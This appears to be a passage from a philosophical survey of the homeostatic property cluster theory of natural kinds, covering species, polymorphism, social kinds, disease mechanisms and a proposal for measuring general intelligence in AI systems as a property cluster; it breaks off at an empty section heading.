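Tigers resemble one another partly because they interbreed. Interbreeding spreads useful new genes through the population, while genes that work badly with the common ones tend to disappear. Genetic similarity also helps make interbreeding possible, because genes affect how animals court and whether their offspring are fertile. Boyd's definition requires this sort of mutual support.

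Common descent also keeps members of a species alike. Tigers, for example, inherit much the same traits from their shared ancestors, with few changes. The way embryos develop also limits how far a species can vary. Nearly all mammals, from mice to giraffes, have seven neck bones, probably because changes that would alter the number tend to cause other defects. Finally, members of a species usually live in similar ways and face similar dangers. If foxes catch the slowest hares in every valley, hares will be fast in every valley, even if hares from different valleys never meet.

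The importance of these causes varies from species to species. Many dandelions produce seeds without sex, so interbreeding cannot explain why they resemble one another, and descent and selection must explain more of the resemblance. According to Wilson and colleagues, which cause matters most in a given case is an empirical question.

Most of the causes that keep members of a species similar also involve relations to other organisms or to the environment. A glass of H2O is water whatever its history, but a creature with a tiger's body that formed by accident in a swamp would lack the shared ancestry that helps make tigers alike.

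Wilson and colleagues give an abstract example of how such kinds can vary. Suppose a kind has a cluster of ten properties, *a* to *j*. One member has *a*, *c*, *e* and *g*, and another has *b*, *d*, *f* and *h*. Both can belong to the kind although they share none of the ten properties. A third thing has *g*, *h*, *i* and *j*, so it shares a property with each of them, yet it may not belong. Like Boyd, Wilson and colleagues argue that this does not make classification arbitrary, because membership in such cases depends on the causes that connect the properties, not on the number of properties.

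Biologists do classify in this way. The fruit flies *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* look almost identical, but they are two species because they breed separately even though they live in the same places. *Taxonomy, Polymorphism, and History* (Ereshefsky and Matthen 2005) describes the opposite case in hemlock trees. One sort is a mountain shrub and another is a tall tree that grows lower down, but both belong to one species, and a cutting from either will take the other's form if planted at the other's altitude.

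A further question is what all species have in common. A survey from the 1990s listed 25 definitions of a species then in use, based on interbreeding, ancestry, ecological role and so on. The philosopher Marc Ereshefsky concluded that "species" covers at least three different categories and that biologists should drop the word. Wilson and colleagues think this is premature because the features used in these definitions usually occur together and help to cause one another. For instance, populations that interbreed generally also share ancestors and a way of life. Wilson and colleagues therefore treat the category of species as a property cluster too, with each definition describing one aspect of it.

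### Why evolution produces borderline cases

Suppose three populations of salamanders, A, B and C, live side by side along a mountain range. A can breed with B, and B with C, but A and C have diverged too far to breed with each other. If the ability to interbreed were enough to put two animals in the same species, A would belong with B and B with C, so A would also belong with C. Ereshefsky and Matthen describe real chains of this kind, which biologists call ring species because the populations often encircle an obstacle. Greenish warblers, for example, live around the Tibetan Plateau, and the two ends of their chain meet in Siberia, where the birds rarely interbreed.

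The biologist Ernst Mayr defined species by interbreeding and counted a whole ring of populations as one species, since genes can still pass from population A to population C through B. This is sensible, but it has the strange consequence that if a disease killed every salamander in B, A and C would become two species without any change in the surviving animals. While B survives, a biologist could know everything about who breeds with whom and still find no fact that decides whether A and C are "really" one species or two.

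Similar chains connect every living species to its ancestors, though most of their members are dead. In a slowly changing lineage, every animal could have bred with its parents' generation, and a sharp line between the old species and the new one would separate some mother from her own young. New species usually form when populations diverge over many generations, so at some stage the populations must be neither clearly separate nor clearly united. Boyd could therefore say that evolutionary theory predicts intermediate populations.

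Some species form without passing through such a stage. In the early twentieth century, goatsbeards that settlers had brought from Europe to the north-western United States began to hybridize, and some of the hybrids doubled their chromosomes. These hybrids could then breed with one another but hardly at all with either parent species. So although evolution inevitably produces borderline cases, a particular species may have a fairly definite beginning.

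### Sexes, castes and caterpillars

Members of one species can differ from each other far more than the two fruit fly species do. In some ants, the soldiers are nearly 200 times the size of the workers and have differently shaped heads. A May beetle starts life as a grub. Slime moulds spend part of their lives as separate amoebae, which later gather into a slug about a millimetre long. The slug crawls away and turns into a stalk. Biologists call stable differences within a species polymorphism.

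Ereshefsky and Matthen think that Boyd's account cannot handle polymorphism because it tries to explain the wrong thing. On their reading, Boyd wants to explain why the members of a species are alike, and treats differences between them only as exceptions. But an ant colony that contains both soldiers and workers is not defective. The biologist E. O. Wilson explained the proportions of the castes by what the colony needs to survive various emergencies. He predicted, for example, that the more specialized and efficient a caste becomes, the fewer of its members a colony will have. This kind of explanation concerns the mix of ants in the colony and has little to do with resemblance between individual ants.

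Natural selection can also make members of a species less alike. If slow, strong animals and fast, fragile ones both do better than animals in between, a population will tend to divide into two types. Ereshefsky and Matthen therefore recommend that biologists explain how traits are distributed in a population, whether or not the distribution is uniform. They call this approach population structure theory.

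Boyd's solution was to include conditional properties in the cluster, such as "if male and in the first moult, then *P*". Males and females, or grubs and beetles, can then share many of these properties even though they look different. Ereshefsky and Matthen reply that this method could turn any difference into a shared property. Bees and apes, for example, could share the property of having antennae if they have one set of genes and hair if they have another. Boyd might insist that a single mechanism must lie behind all the shared properties, which would rule out a kind made up of bees and apes. But male and female mammals have different chromosomes and develop differently, so this requirement may also rule out most mammal species.

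We could treat male elk and female elk as two kinds, each with its own cluster, and that would be enough for many predictions. But as Ereshefsky and Matthen point out, we cannot explain what male elk have in common without mentioning the females. Male elk probably have large antlers because of sexual selection, which depends on how males and females behave towards each other.

Wilson and colleagues find the objection "bizarre", since defenders of HPC kinds had discussed polymorphism from the start. They regard conditional properties as an ordinary part of what biologists know, and they expect each smaller cluster within a species to have its own mechanisms. They also observe that an animal belongs to several kinds at once. Some of a gorilla's traits are best explained by her being a gorilla, and others by her being female. Brigandt adds that an account of species membership does not have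 to explain every difference between members. Males and females belong to the same species because of what they share, including their ancestry, and the sex chromosomes can explain why they differ.

This is a good defence of the claim that polymorphic species are projectible. Someone who has studied one ant colony can predict what the queens, workers and soldiers of the next colony will look like. But the defence fits poorly with Boyd's occasional claim that the members of a species are pretty uniform and that their shared features matter most, which is not a natural description of ants. It would be better to say that what we learn about some members tells us what to expect of others, who may be quite unlike them.

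The philosopher Manolo Martínez builds on this idea in *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism*. He rejects Boyd's conditional properties because it is often unclear what they mean. For example, it is hard to say what a particular female would have been like if she had been male, since the facts that made her exist may be inseparable from the facts that made her female. Martínez also rejects Magnus's proposal to find the mechanism that produces one form and count everything else it produces as a member of the kind. Sexual reproduction between cats produces both males and females, as Magnus wanted, but it also produces mutants. The descendants of some mutants may one day form a new species, and Magnus's rule would still count them as cats.

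Martínez instead changes what it means for properties to occur together. On the usual reading, they occur in the same individual. Martínez requires only that finding one of them carries information about where the other will be. Antlers and milk are never found together in a single red deer, because only males have antlers and only females produce milk. But suppose that half of the woods in a region have both stags and milk-producing hinds, and the rest have no red deer. The probability that a particular wood contains milk-producing hinds is 0.5 before a visitor sees any deer, and 1 once the visitor has seen a stag. By the measure of the previous section, the two properties carry one bit of information about each other.

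The larger unit in this case is a pair or a herd, or, for ants, a group of castes. Such units recur in much the same form, and their parts differ from each other in the same ways each time. Martínez compares them to cells, which nobody denies form a kind even though a cell's parts are as different as a nucleus and a mitochondrion. The approach also works for species such as the triplewart seadevil, a deep-sea fish whose tiny males attach to the females. Martínez doubts that the few traits the two sexes share would distinguish them from related species.

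However, information alone cannot unite a species. Most species of fig tree depend on one or a few species of wasp for pollination, and those wasps breed only inside the figs. Ripe figs are therefore excellent evidence of wasps nearby, but biologists do not put the tree and the wasp in one species, because the two exchange no genes and their last common ancestor lived a very long time ago. Martínez makes the notion of clustering more exact, but we still need to know the causes to tell which clusters are species.

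### Are species individuals?

Ereshefsky and Matthen also object that Boyd's account is not historical enough. Boyd discussed a species that arose from several separate hybridizations, and he was willing to count the separate lineages as one species because they tended to evolve in similar ways. Ereshefsky and Matthen say that most taxonomists regard a group with several origins as artificial. They think a species has to form a single line of descent, because evolution requires each generation to pass information to the next.

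Botanists are sometimes less strict. The new American goatsbeards have arisen repeatedly, in different towns, from the same two parent species, and botanists use one name for plants that come from separate hybridizations. Wilson and colleagues reply more generally that, under Boyd's theory, the definition of a kind can include its history but need not. Biologists have to find out whether history belongs in the definition of a species, and they have mostly found that it does. In *Homeostasis, Higher Taxa, and Monophyly* (2010), which concerns groups larger than a species, Boyd concedes that the emergence of a property cluster would not always coincide with a unique event in which one species split from another. He therefore proposes to revise the notion of monophyly, which traditionally applies to a group consisting of an ancestor and all its descendants.

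Some biologists and philosophers think that history matters so much that species are not kinds at all. The biologist Michael Ghiselin in 1974 and the philosopher David Hull in 1978 argued that each species is an individual, meaning a particular thing with a location in space and time. On this view, a tiger is a part of its species, as a cell is part of a body, and not a member of it. A species begins at some place and time, changes, and eventually dies out, as the dodo did. If very similar birds evolved on another planet, they would not be dodos. By contrast, if every atom of gold were destroyed and a star later made more, the new atoms would still be gold. Brigandt, in *Biological Species*, reports that the view of species as individuals is still dominant, at least among biologists.

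Wilson and colleagues object that species lack the unity of ordinary individuals. The parts of a tiger's body touch and work together, whereas two tigers may live a thousand miles apart and never affect each other. Brigandt describes this difference using two sorts of cohesion. Neighbours who organize a political campaign have integrative cohesion because they act on one another. If the same neighbours all light candles and ring the electricity company during a power cut without talking to each other, they show response cohesion. Species have a lot of response cohesion, because similar animals in similar surroundings tend to change in similar ways, but little integrative cohesion.

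The view is also hard to extend to the rest of biology. Ecologists generalize about predators, but nobody thinks that all sharks, spiders and hawks are parts of one scattered thing.

Boyd thought it matters little whether species are kinds or individuals. If *Panthera tigris* is an individual, biologists must still determine which animals are parts of it and how much it can change while remaining the same individual. To do this, they must look at descent, interbreeding and the other causes that would define it if it were a kind. Brigandt makes essentially the same argument and suggests that biologists can talk in whichever way suits their purpose. It is convenient to treat a species as an individual when studying how it evolves, and as a kind when classifying specimens or predicting what the next one will be like.

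Boyd and Brigandt seem right that no biological prediction depends on whether we call species kinds or individuals. But Ghiselin and Hull's argument does show how much species differ from gold. For most biologists, whether a bird is in the extension of "dodo" depends on its ancestry, and information about its body alone would not settle the matter.

### Feudal economies, roles and doctrines

Boyd thought his account also fitted many social kinds, including feudal economies, social roles, and religious or scientific doctrines. In a typical feudal economy, lords held land from a king or a greater lord in return for military service. Peasants worked the land, owed labour or rent, and often could not leave. Lords ran the local courts, and the central government was weak. Hardly any real society had all of these features to the full.

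We can see why the features of feudalism might go together. A king with little money could not pay an army in cash, so he paid it in land. The land was worth little without people to work it, so lords had a reason to tie peasants to it, and they could use their courts to do so. A king whose soldiers served other lords first would find it hard to take these powers back. Norms reinforced the incentives, since a vassal who broke his oath risked his reputation as well as his land.

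Historians disagree about whether the features clustered. In the 1990s, Susan Reynolds argued that fiefs and vassalage were much less uniform and less closely connected in the earlier Middle Ages than the textbooks suggested, and that later lawyers had imposed much of the pattern on the evidence. If she is right, "feudal economy" is a worse category than Boyd assumed, however many historians have used it. The dispute counts in favour of Boyd's approach to social kinds, because it shows that research can reveal when a claim about a property cluster is wrong.

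Historians have also compared medieval Europe with medieval Japan, where warriors held rights over land in return for service to a lord. Neither society copied the other, but if similar causes produced similar arrangements in both, an economist could reasonably put those arrangements in one kind. Descent matters less here than for species, so the historical objection that Ereshefsky and Matthen bring against Boyd does not apply to every social kind.

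The beliefs in a doctrine go together partly because they are handed down together and partly because some of them are reasons for others. Behaviourists in psychology, for example, tended to distrust introspection, to study learning in animals and to explain behaviour by the environment. They did not all agree, and Edward Tolman, who considered himself a behaviourist, wrote about the "cognitive maps" of rats. Teachers passed the behaviourist beliefs on to students as a package, but distrust of introspection was also a reason to study animals such as rats, which cannot give introspective reports. The traits of a species are not linked in this way, since having stripes is not a reason for having claws.

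Churches deliberately maintain the cluster of beliefs and habits their members share. They write creeds, examine candidates for the priesthood and sometimes expel heretics. A doctrine can therefore have an official definition that its adherents may not follow. A sociologist who wanted to predict how Catholics vote or how many children they have would do better to study the beliefs and habits that cluster among them than to read the catechism.

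### When the classification is one of the causes

Many of the causes that hold social kinds together work through people's beliefs, including their beliefs about the kinds themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the norms and practices that help make someone a member of a social kind may change because we classify people into kinds. Ian Hacking called this kind of feedback "looping effects". People who learn how they have been classified may change how they act or think of themselves, and experts may then have to revise the classification to fit them.

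Hacking's best-known case is multiple personality. Around 1970, psychiatrists considered it extremely rare, and the typical patient seemed to have two or three personalities. After several cases became famous, many more unhappy people began to show the symptoms. By Hacking's account, the average number of personalities rose to 17 within about a decade. Clinicians then added the new features to their descriptions of the condition, and more patients learned about them from books, television and therapists.

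A classification can also change things that are unaware of it. Kennel clubs wrote standards for how each breed of dog should look, and breeders then produced dogs that matched the standards more and more closely. The effects of a diagnosis are harder to predict because patients can read it and embrace it, resent it or campaign against it.

The philosopher Ron Mallon, who uses Boyd's theory to explain how human categories work, argues that classification can keep a human kind stable as well as change it, so looping need not make human kinds change too fast to be projectible. In Mallon's account, a community has a label for certain people and a set of beliefs about them, and everybody knows that the others share these beliefs. People treat those with the label in line with the beliefs, and those with the label often find that they benefit from conforming. Their behaviour makes the beliefs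 look true, and the next generation learns them.

In an invented society, the eldest son inherits the farm. His parents teach him to run it, neighbours hope to marry their daughters to him, and his younger brothers expect to join the army or the Church. As adults, eldest sons tend to be richer than their brothers and to know more about cattle. Nothing in their internal makeup explains this. If a midwife mixed up first-born twin boys and everyone believed her, these properties would depend on which twin was called the eldest, not on which was born first.

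The people involved may be quite wrong about why the properties cluster. Members of a hereditary nobility have often believed that they were brave or refined because of their blood. In Mallon's terms, a real cluster may have existed, maintained by wealth, training and deference, without the hidden essence people imagined. This resembles Kripke's cases of mistaken belief about gold, except that here the mistaken belief helps cause the cluster. Correcting a false theory of gold does not change gold, but if people stopped believing in noble blood, some of the properties would gradually stop occurring together.

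### Sorting things by their paths over time

Boyd allowed the properties of a kind to change. Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, go further and sort things by how they change. They think many kinds seem to have blurred boundaries only because researchers compare their members at a single moment. For instance, countries with large public debts tend to grow more slowly than others. But when economists plotted countries' growth against their debt between 1946 and 2009, the points formed a continuous cloud, and attempts to find a level of debt that separates healthy economies from stagnating ones have so far failed. Serpico and Guala suggest that clearer divisions may appear if we follow countries for centuries.

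The word "homeorhetic" comes from the Greek for "similar flow". The biologist Conrad Waddington pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys. At a fork, a small push can send the ball either way. Once it is in a valley, a small push moves it only a little way up the side, and it rolls back. Serpico and Guala propose that a kind begins at a fork and that its members are the things travelling down the same valley. Members at different points along the valley may therefore look very different, and one that has just passed the fork may look more like its neighbour in the next valley than like older members of its own kind.

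Their main social example is the agrarian state, the most common kind of large political organization between the invention of writing and the industrial revolution. They rely on a theory by the sociologist Jack Goldstone, which Peter Turchin later expressed mathematically. While a state is young and land is plentiful, a growing population produces a growing surplus beyond its basic needs. The government and the landowners take part of this surplus and spend some of it on roads and irrigation, which allows the population to grow further. But armies, officials and rich families also multiply. As the population approaches the most the land can support, the surplus shrinks, but at least as many people still live off it.

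The state has then reached a tipping point, from which the theory describes three possible paths. The state may collapse, and the population then falls to the lower level that a society without a state can support. Its elites may instead fight over what is left, sometimes for a very long time, until a new period of growth begins. Or the state may conquer more land, which raises the maximum population and postpones the crisis until the empire reaches its own limits. Two states with the same population and revenue at the tipping point can thus belong to different kinds because they are on different paths.

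Boyd's kinds let us infer that a thing with some of a kind's properties probably has the others, whereas Serpico and Guala's let us infer where a thing is likely to end up. Serpico and Guala believe that property clusters describe the stable periods between tipping points, when causes such as famine, crime and migration keep a population roughly level. They offer their account as a complement to Boyd's.

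Serpico and Guala apply the same ideas to revolutions, using models in which people decide whether to protest by looking at how many others do. A classic example by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how a small difference between two crowds can lead to very different outcomes. In a crowd of 100 people, one will protest no matter what, another will join once one person is protesting, a third once two are, and so on up to the last, who waits for 99. The first protester brings in the second, the second brings in the third, and soon all 100 are protesting. If the person who was waiting for one protester is replaced by somebody who waits for two, the first person protests alone. The average number of protesters that people wait for rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, and no observer could have told the two crowds apart beforehand.

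The example supports Serpico and Guala's claim that things that look alike may develop very differently. However, it doesn't show that paths are more fundamental than properties. The two crowds already differed in one property at the start, since one person was slightly more cautious, and this explains why they took different paths. A defender of Boyd could add this difference to the cluster, although it may be impossible in practice to observe it in time. Serpico and Guala admit that researchers often recognize a tipping point only after it has passed.

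They also accept that human interests partly determine which forks matter and when two paths are similar enough to count as the same. This leaves much to decide about agrarian states. The theory puts infighting and expansion on separate paths, but Rome seems to have been on both in the first century BC, when its elite fought a series of civil wars while the state was conquering Gaul, Syria and Egypt.

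## Which causes count as the mechanism

Because Boyd made the causes of a cluster part of the kind's definition, the boundaries of an HPC kind are objective only if there is an objective fact about which causes those are. Boyd said little about this. As Ereshefsky and Reydon point out, he used "mechanism" so broadly that anything that repeatedly makes properties occur together would count. Many of his followers have used the word more strictly, for a set of parts whose organized activity produces a result, as the chambers and valves of a heart pump blood. On either reading, a cluster can have several causes, and the kind's boundary can differ depending on which of them is used to define it.

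### Splitting and merging kinds

In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events (declarative memory), but he could still learn skills (procedural memory), such as tracing a star seen only in a mirror. Cases like his led neuroscientists to distinguish the two. Craver sets out the reasoning in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*. Damage can disrupt either sort of memory without the other, so they must have different structural bases. An instance of a natural kind has only one such basis, so declarative and procedural memory are two kinds.

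The same rule can merge kinds. If psychiatrists found a single mechanism behind major and minor depression, they would have a reason to treat the two as one disorder.

Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, doubts that mechanisms can serve as an "objective arbiter" when scientists disagree about which kinds to recognize, partly because the answer can depend on which mechanism they use. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, illustrate this with two infections. People catch HIV in different ways, for instance through sex or shared syringes, but the virus then damages the immune system in much the same way. Syphilis, by contrast, can begin with the same kind of infection and years later damage the heart in one patient and the brain in another. Sorting cases by how they began would split HIV and keep late syphilis together,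 while sorting them by what is happening in the body now would do the reverse. An official planning a needle exchange needs to know how people became infected, but a doctor choosing a drug for HIV usually does not.

### Where a mechanism ends

Even if everyone agrees to consult the process in the body, they still have to decide how far it extends. In type 2 diabetes, muscle and liver cells respond poorly to insulin, and the pancreas eventually fails to make up for this. The mechanism could also include the fat tissue that makes the cells less responsive, or the diet that built up the fat. Craver thinks that nothing in nature determines where the mechanism ends, because a mechanism is always a mechanism *for* something that an investigator wants to explain.

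Investigators must also decide how much detail matters. No two patients have exactly the same mechanism, so a detailed enough description would give each patient a separate disease. Craver observes that any difference we can detect must have some effect, and that whether an effect is too small to matter depends on what we care about. Investigators therefore can't settle how much detail to include by counting only the differences that affect the outcome.

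On the strict version of the account, two liver cells belong to one kind because the same kind of mechanism maintains their properties. The account then has to explain what makes two mechanisms the same kind. If they are the same kind because a further kind of mechanism maintains both, the same question arises about that further kind. If they are the same kind because they have the same kinds of parts doing the same kinds of things, we need an account of those kinds too.

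Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, considers two ways out of the regress. One is to define a kind by a particular mechanism rather than a type of mechanism, but then Slater's liver cells and his wife's would be different kinds of cell. The other is to hope that the regress ends at something with a microstructural essence, such as a molecule. Slater allows that this may sometimes happen but sees no reason to expect it always, since biological parts tend to vary as much as the wholes they make up. In practice, biologists sort liver cells without answering the question. The regress is a problem for anyone who wants mechanisms to explain what a kind is, but less so for anyone who only uses them to find kinds.

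### Stability without a mechanism

Slater argues that a mechanism is not enough to make a category projectible. His guest room has a thermostat, a clear example of a homeostatic mechanism, but if the wiring is unreliable, the room may still be freezing by morning. To explain why the temperature stayed constant during a visit, we need to know why the thermostat kept its power as well as how it works. Slater imagines building a robot to switch the thermostat back on whenever it fails, but then something has to keep the robot working.

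Slater also argues that a kind does not need a mechanism. The two nearly identical species of fruit fly do not interbreed, yet their genus also has a cluster of typical properties. Many of these properties persist because nothing has disturbed them since the flies' common ancestor, and Slater thinks "homeostasis" is the wrong word for that. Reproduction copies traits from parent to offspring, but it also passes on the variations that change a species, so it would count as a stabilizing mechanism only when the species happened to stay the same.

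Natural selection can even work against a cluster that is still useful. It may be slowly dividing a bird species into short-beaked and long-beaked forms, but a vet treating the birds this year can ignore that because the cluster will hold long enough.

Boyd could accept much of this. Common descent was on his list of causes, and Onishi and Serpico note that by 1999 he allowed that some clusters hold together with no homeostatic mechanism. Slater goes further and removes mechanisms from the definition, calling the result a stable property cluster. He argues that prediction requires only that the properties stay together, whatever the reason.

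A cluster could be stable in the sense that each thing that has the properties tends to keep them. Slater does not mean this. He compares the properties to a clique of five friends. If three of them are at the mall, the other two are probably there as well, though all five may leave in a minute. Let [*K*] be a cluster of properties, and let [*K*₁], [*K*₂] and so on be sub-clusters, each containing some but not all of them. The cluster has "cliquish stability" if, for every thing *x* and for many of the sub-clusters,

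*p* □→ (([*K*₁]*x* ⇒ [*K*]*x*) ∧ ([*K*₂]*x* ⇒ [*K*]*x*) ∧ …).

Here [*K*]*x* means that *x* has a good many of the properties in the cluster. The double arrow means "makes it probable that", and the boxed arrow means "if this had been so, that would have been so". The formula must also hold for chains of suppositions: if *q* had been so, then if *p* had been so, and so on. The suppositions have to meet three conditions:

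- They are consistent with the probable connections between the sub-clusters and the cluster.
- They are consistent with the laws of nature.
- They are relevant to the inquiry in question.

The earlier invented example with a single mechanism shows what the double arrow requires. If a thing has three of the five properties and the other two are unchecked, there is about a 90 per cent chance that it has each of them, and about a 99 per cent chance that it has at least four of the five. For cliquish stability, such connections would also have to hold when circumstances change in relevant ways.

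Slater illustrates relevance with blood groups. Anthropologists have believed that people of entirely Native American descent have blood type O or A, because the small group that first crossed from Siberia happened to lack the gene variant for type B. In an emergency, a doctor can rely on this generalization whether the transfusion comes early or late. The generalization might have been false if the weather had been different twelve thousand years ago, but that possibility is irrelevant to the doctor.

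Slater's kinds, like Boyd's, are therefore relative to a field of inquiry. Fields can differ over how many properties they expect in a cluster, how closely the properties must go together and which suppositions are relevant. Slater accepts this and describes being a natural kind as a status a category can have for a particular inquiry. He adds that some categories, such as electrons, might be useful to any discipline trying to understand the natural world, whatever its other aims.

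### Kinds as nodes in a causal network

In *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, Khalidi (2015) keeps causes in the account of kinds but drops the requirement that something hold the cluster together. On this account, a kind consists of a few core properties that cause many others. For gold, the core is atomic number 79 together with one of the few mass numbers that make the nucleus stable enough to last. Under suitable conditions, many such atoms together produce gold's density, colour and melting point of 1337 K. In a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects, a natural kind is a point from which arrows lead to many others, directly or through intermediate points.

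Khalidi's account, unlike Slater's, explains why a kind's properties are correlated. We can reliably infer gold's melting point from its colour, lustre and malleability, or the other way round. But we cannot tell from these correlations alone that the melting point and the other properties do not produce each other, and that they all depend on the atoms. Khalidi's account also covers both elements and fruit flies, and leaves out only things such as quarks, whose properties may go together as a brute fact.

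Onishi and Serpico argue that Craver's problems arise again when we draw the diagram. Suppose gold behaves the same way at two slightly different temperatures. We could draw the atomic structure as one point and treat the temperature as a background condition. We could also include the temperature in the point, or draw gold at each temperature as a separate point. The diagrams describe the same causes but contain different numbers of kinds.

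In another of their examples, uranium-238 decays into thorium-234. Since the uranium produced the thorium, are all of the thorium's properties derivative? Khalidi has a reasonable answer, which is that an atom of thorium-234 would behave the same way however it formed. The temperature example is harder to answer but less worrying, because a chemist would make the same predictions using any of the three diagrams.

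Slater avoids these difficulties by not mentioning causes, but Onishi and Serpico think that this leaves him unable to justify some inferences about newly discovered properties. In 2013 two biologists reported tiny gears on the legs of a young planthopper, which synchronize the legs when the insect jumps. Anyone who finds such gears on one insect will expect them on others of its species, because such a complicated structure is unlikely to be an accident. But a cluster of properties that biologists already knew about gives no reason to expect a new one. Slater could reply that complicated organs have usually turned out to be common to a species. This is true, but a parasite can also cause a complicated growth on one insect, and a biologist has to think about causes to tell the two cases apart.

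Slater's account also has trouble with substances that change state. Molten gold and solid gold have different clusters of properties. Even if each cluster is stable at its own temperatures, we still need a reason to call them two states of one substance. The obvious reason is that the same atoms produce both.

Slater seems right about what makes a category useful for prediction, and Khalidi seems right about how scientists find out which categories will stay useful. Both accounts still depend on human interests, Slater's to determine which suppositions are relevant and Khalidi's to determine how to draw the diagram.

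### Categories that do not fit

Ereshefsky and Reydon object more broadly that the theory does not match the categories scientists use. Microbiologists have traditionally put two bacteria in the same species if DNA strands from one bind to strands from the other to a degree of at least 70 per cent. They chose this figure because they wanted stable, easily identified groups, and bacteria grouped this way also tend to look and behave alike. They did not derive it from a theory of what holds a species together.

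Kinds defined partly by function are another problem. Genes, for example, belong to a kind partly because of what they do in a cell, and different stretches of DNA can do the same job. Predators may have little in common besides eating other animals. A population that has just branched off from its parent species poses the opposite problem. Its members still closely resemble the parent species, so Boyd's account seems to keep the two together, whereas taxonomists who classify by ancestry would separate them.

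The bacteria are a weaker counterexample than they seem. If similar DNA goes with similar behaviour, something must produce the connection, even if microbiologists have no need to mention it. Ereshefsky and Reydon call this reply a "philosophical overlay" on the science. But Boyd was trying to explain why categories work, and his explanation could be correct even if the people who use them care only that they work. The newly separated population is a stronger counterexample, because taxonomists put it in a separate species to record its history, not to predict what its members will be like. A defender can reply that Boyd was concerned only with categories that support prediction. Ereshefsky and Reydon regard this as a restriction philosophers have imposed on science in advance.

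They propose to judge a whole practice of classification instead. Its rules for sorting things should serve its aims, scientists should be able to test its claims or its sorting, and it should produce more successful classifications than its rivals. Some twentieth-century taxonomists failed the first requirement. They aimed to classify organisms by overall similarity without any theory, but organisms are similar in indefinitely many ways, so the taxonomists needed theory to choose which similarities to measure. These requirements can be met without causal mechanisms, but like Slater's definition, they make classifiers' aims part of what determines the kinds.

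### Multiple sclerosis

de Canson (2026), in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, defends the strict version of the theory for diseases, where Craver's objections seem hard to avoid. In multiple sclerosis, immune cells called T cells attack myelin, the sheath that insulates nerve fibres, and summon other immune cells to join in. They leave plaques where the myelin was, and signals no longer travel properly along the nerves. This explains why the typical properties of the disease occur together. Plaques on the optic nerve cause loss of vision, and plaques in the brain appear on scans. Drugs that suppress the immune system help many patients, and disability increases as more myelin disappears. De Canson admits that nobody yet understands how the process leads to fatigue, which for many patients is the worst symptom.

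De Canson distinguishes this underlying process from the causes that started it. Smoking can lead to lung cancer in one person and heart disease in another, and these are different diseases because different processes sustain them. By the same reasoning, HIV infection would be one disease however people catch it.

The philosopher still has to say where the mechanism begins and ends. It might begin when T cells bind to myelin or with whatever triggers them to do so, and it might end with the faulty signals or with the bladder problems they cause. De Canson points out that philosophers of science have several theories of what makes something part of a mechanism, but does not settle the question. On Craver's own theory, roughly, a component belongs to a mechanism if changing the component changes what the whole does, and vice versa. This test can exclude many irrelevant parts, but somebody must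 first decide what counts as the whole and what it does.

De Canson's answer on the level of detail is more persuasive. In relapsing-remitting multiple sclerosis, the body repairs some of the myelin and symptoms partly improve between attacks. In the primary-progressive form, on her account, this repair never takes place and the symptoms do not let up. The two forms share a mechanism only when it is described broadly, so whether patients with them have the same disease depends on the level of detail. De Canson thinks that there is no further fact to discover, and that medicine does not need one. Doctors speak of multiple sclerosis when the difference is unimportant and name the form when it matters, as it does for treatment, since several drugs that reduce relapses have failed in trials on primary-progressive patients.

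This freedom is limited because the options are nested. We can treat the two forms as one disease or two, or group them with other diseases in which T cells attack the body. But we cannot count multiple sclerosis and heart disease as a single disease, because no single mechanism produces those two and nothing else.

Some conditions, such as a shortage of iron or a broken bone, appear to be states of the body with no mechanism. De Canson replies that a slight shortage of iron often causes no symptoms and is not in itself a disease. Iron deficiency anaemia is a disease, because the shortage reduces haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and the lack of oxygen makes people tired, dizzy and short of breath. She accepts that her view excludes injuries, which philosophers often count as diseases but doctors generally don't.

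De Canson's standard handles iron well, since it separates a harmless measurement from a process that explains several symptoms. Her account of injuries is less convincing. A fracture also sets off inflammation and repair, which explain the swelling and much of the course of recovery, so it may have a mechanism by her standard. Her defence is also narrower than Boyd's theory, because she expressly sets aside clusters whose properties support one another without an underlying mechanism, and Boyd allowed for these.

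### Testing for a cluster in AI systems

The same questions arise in measuring general intelligence in AI systems. A 2025 framework by Hendrycks and colleagues scores a system on ten abilities, including reasoning, mathematics and memory, and weights them equally. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, proposes treating general intelligence as an HPC kind instead, a set of abilities and the mechanisms that keep them together. Abilities that matter more to the others, such as reasoning, would get more weight, and evaluators would test a system repeatedly under changed conditions.

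They would test it again after one, three and seven days, in new sessions with no record of the earlier ones. They would shorten the text it can consult, disable its search tools and rephrase the questions. Reynolds suggests three measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- **Profile stability.** Evaluators correlate the system's scores on the ten abilities before and after each change. If *r* is the average correlation, the measure is (1 + *r*) ÷ 2.
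- **Durable learning.** They teach the system something new and calculate what share of its initial score it retains after each delay.
- **Error decay.** They let it try a task several times with feedback. If its error rate falls from 80 to 20 per cent, it has removed three quarters of its errors and scores 0.75, less a penalty if it got worse along the way.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so one very low score reduces it a lot. A system that scored 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 would get about 0.55, while the ordinary average would be 0.67.

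Reynolds wants to distinguish tools that extend an ability from tools that replace a missing one. In an invented comparison, two systems both score 80 per cent on retrieving information, so an ordinary test would not distinguish them. When evaluators degrade their tools, one system falls to 70 per cent and the other to 45. When evaluators remove the tools, the scores fall to 65 and 20.

These are sensible tests of reliability, but they do not quite test for a cluster. The profile measure shows whether one system keeps the same strengths and weaknesses, so a system that was always excellent at mathematics and always hopeless at memory would score very well. In Slater's terms, this is the stability of a single thing, not of a clique. To find out whether the abilities form a cluster, evaluators would have to check whether, across many systems, those that are good at some of the abilities are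 usually good at the rest.

A high score also would not show that a mechanism is at work. If developers leave a model's internal settings unchanged, it will reason as well in a new session next week as it does today, even if nothing is protecting its reasoning. The fruit flies' shared traits likewise persist because nothing has disturbed them. Reynolds also has to decide where the system ends. The proposal evaluates a single model and counts its search tools as external supports, but treats a person's schooling as background. A company that sells the model and its tools together might reasonably want to test them together.

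### How much choice remains

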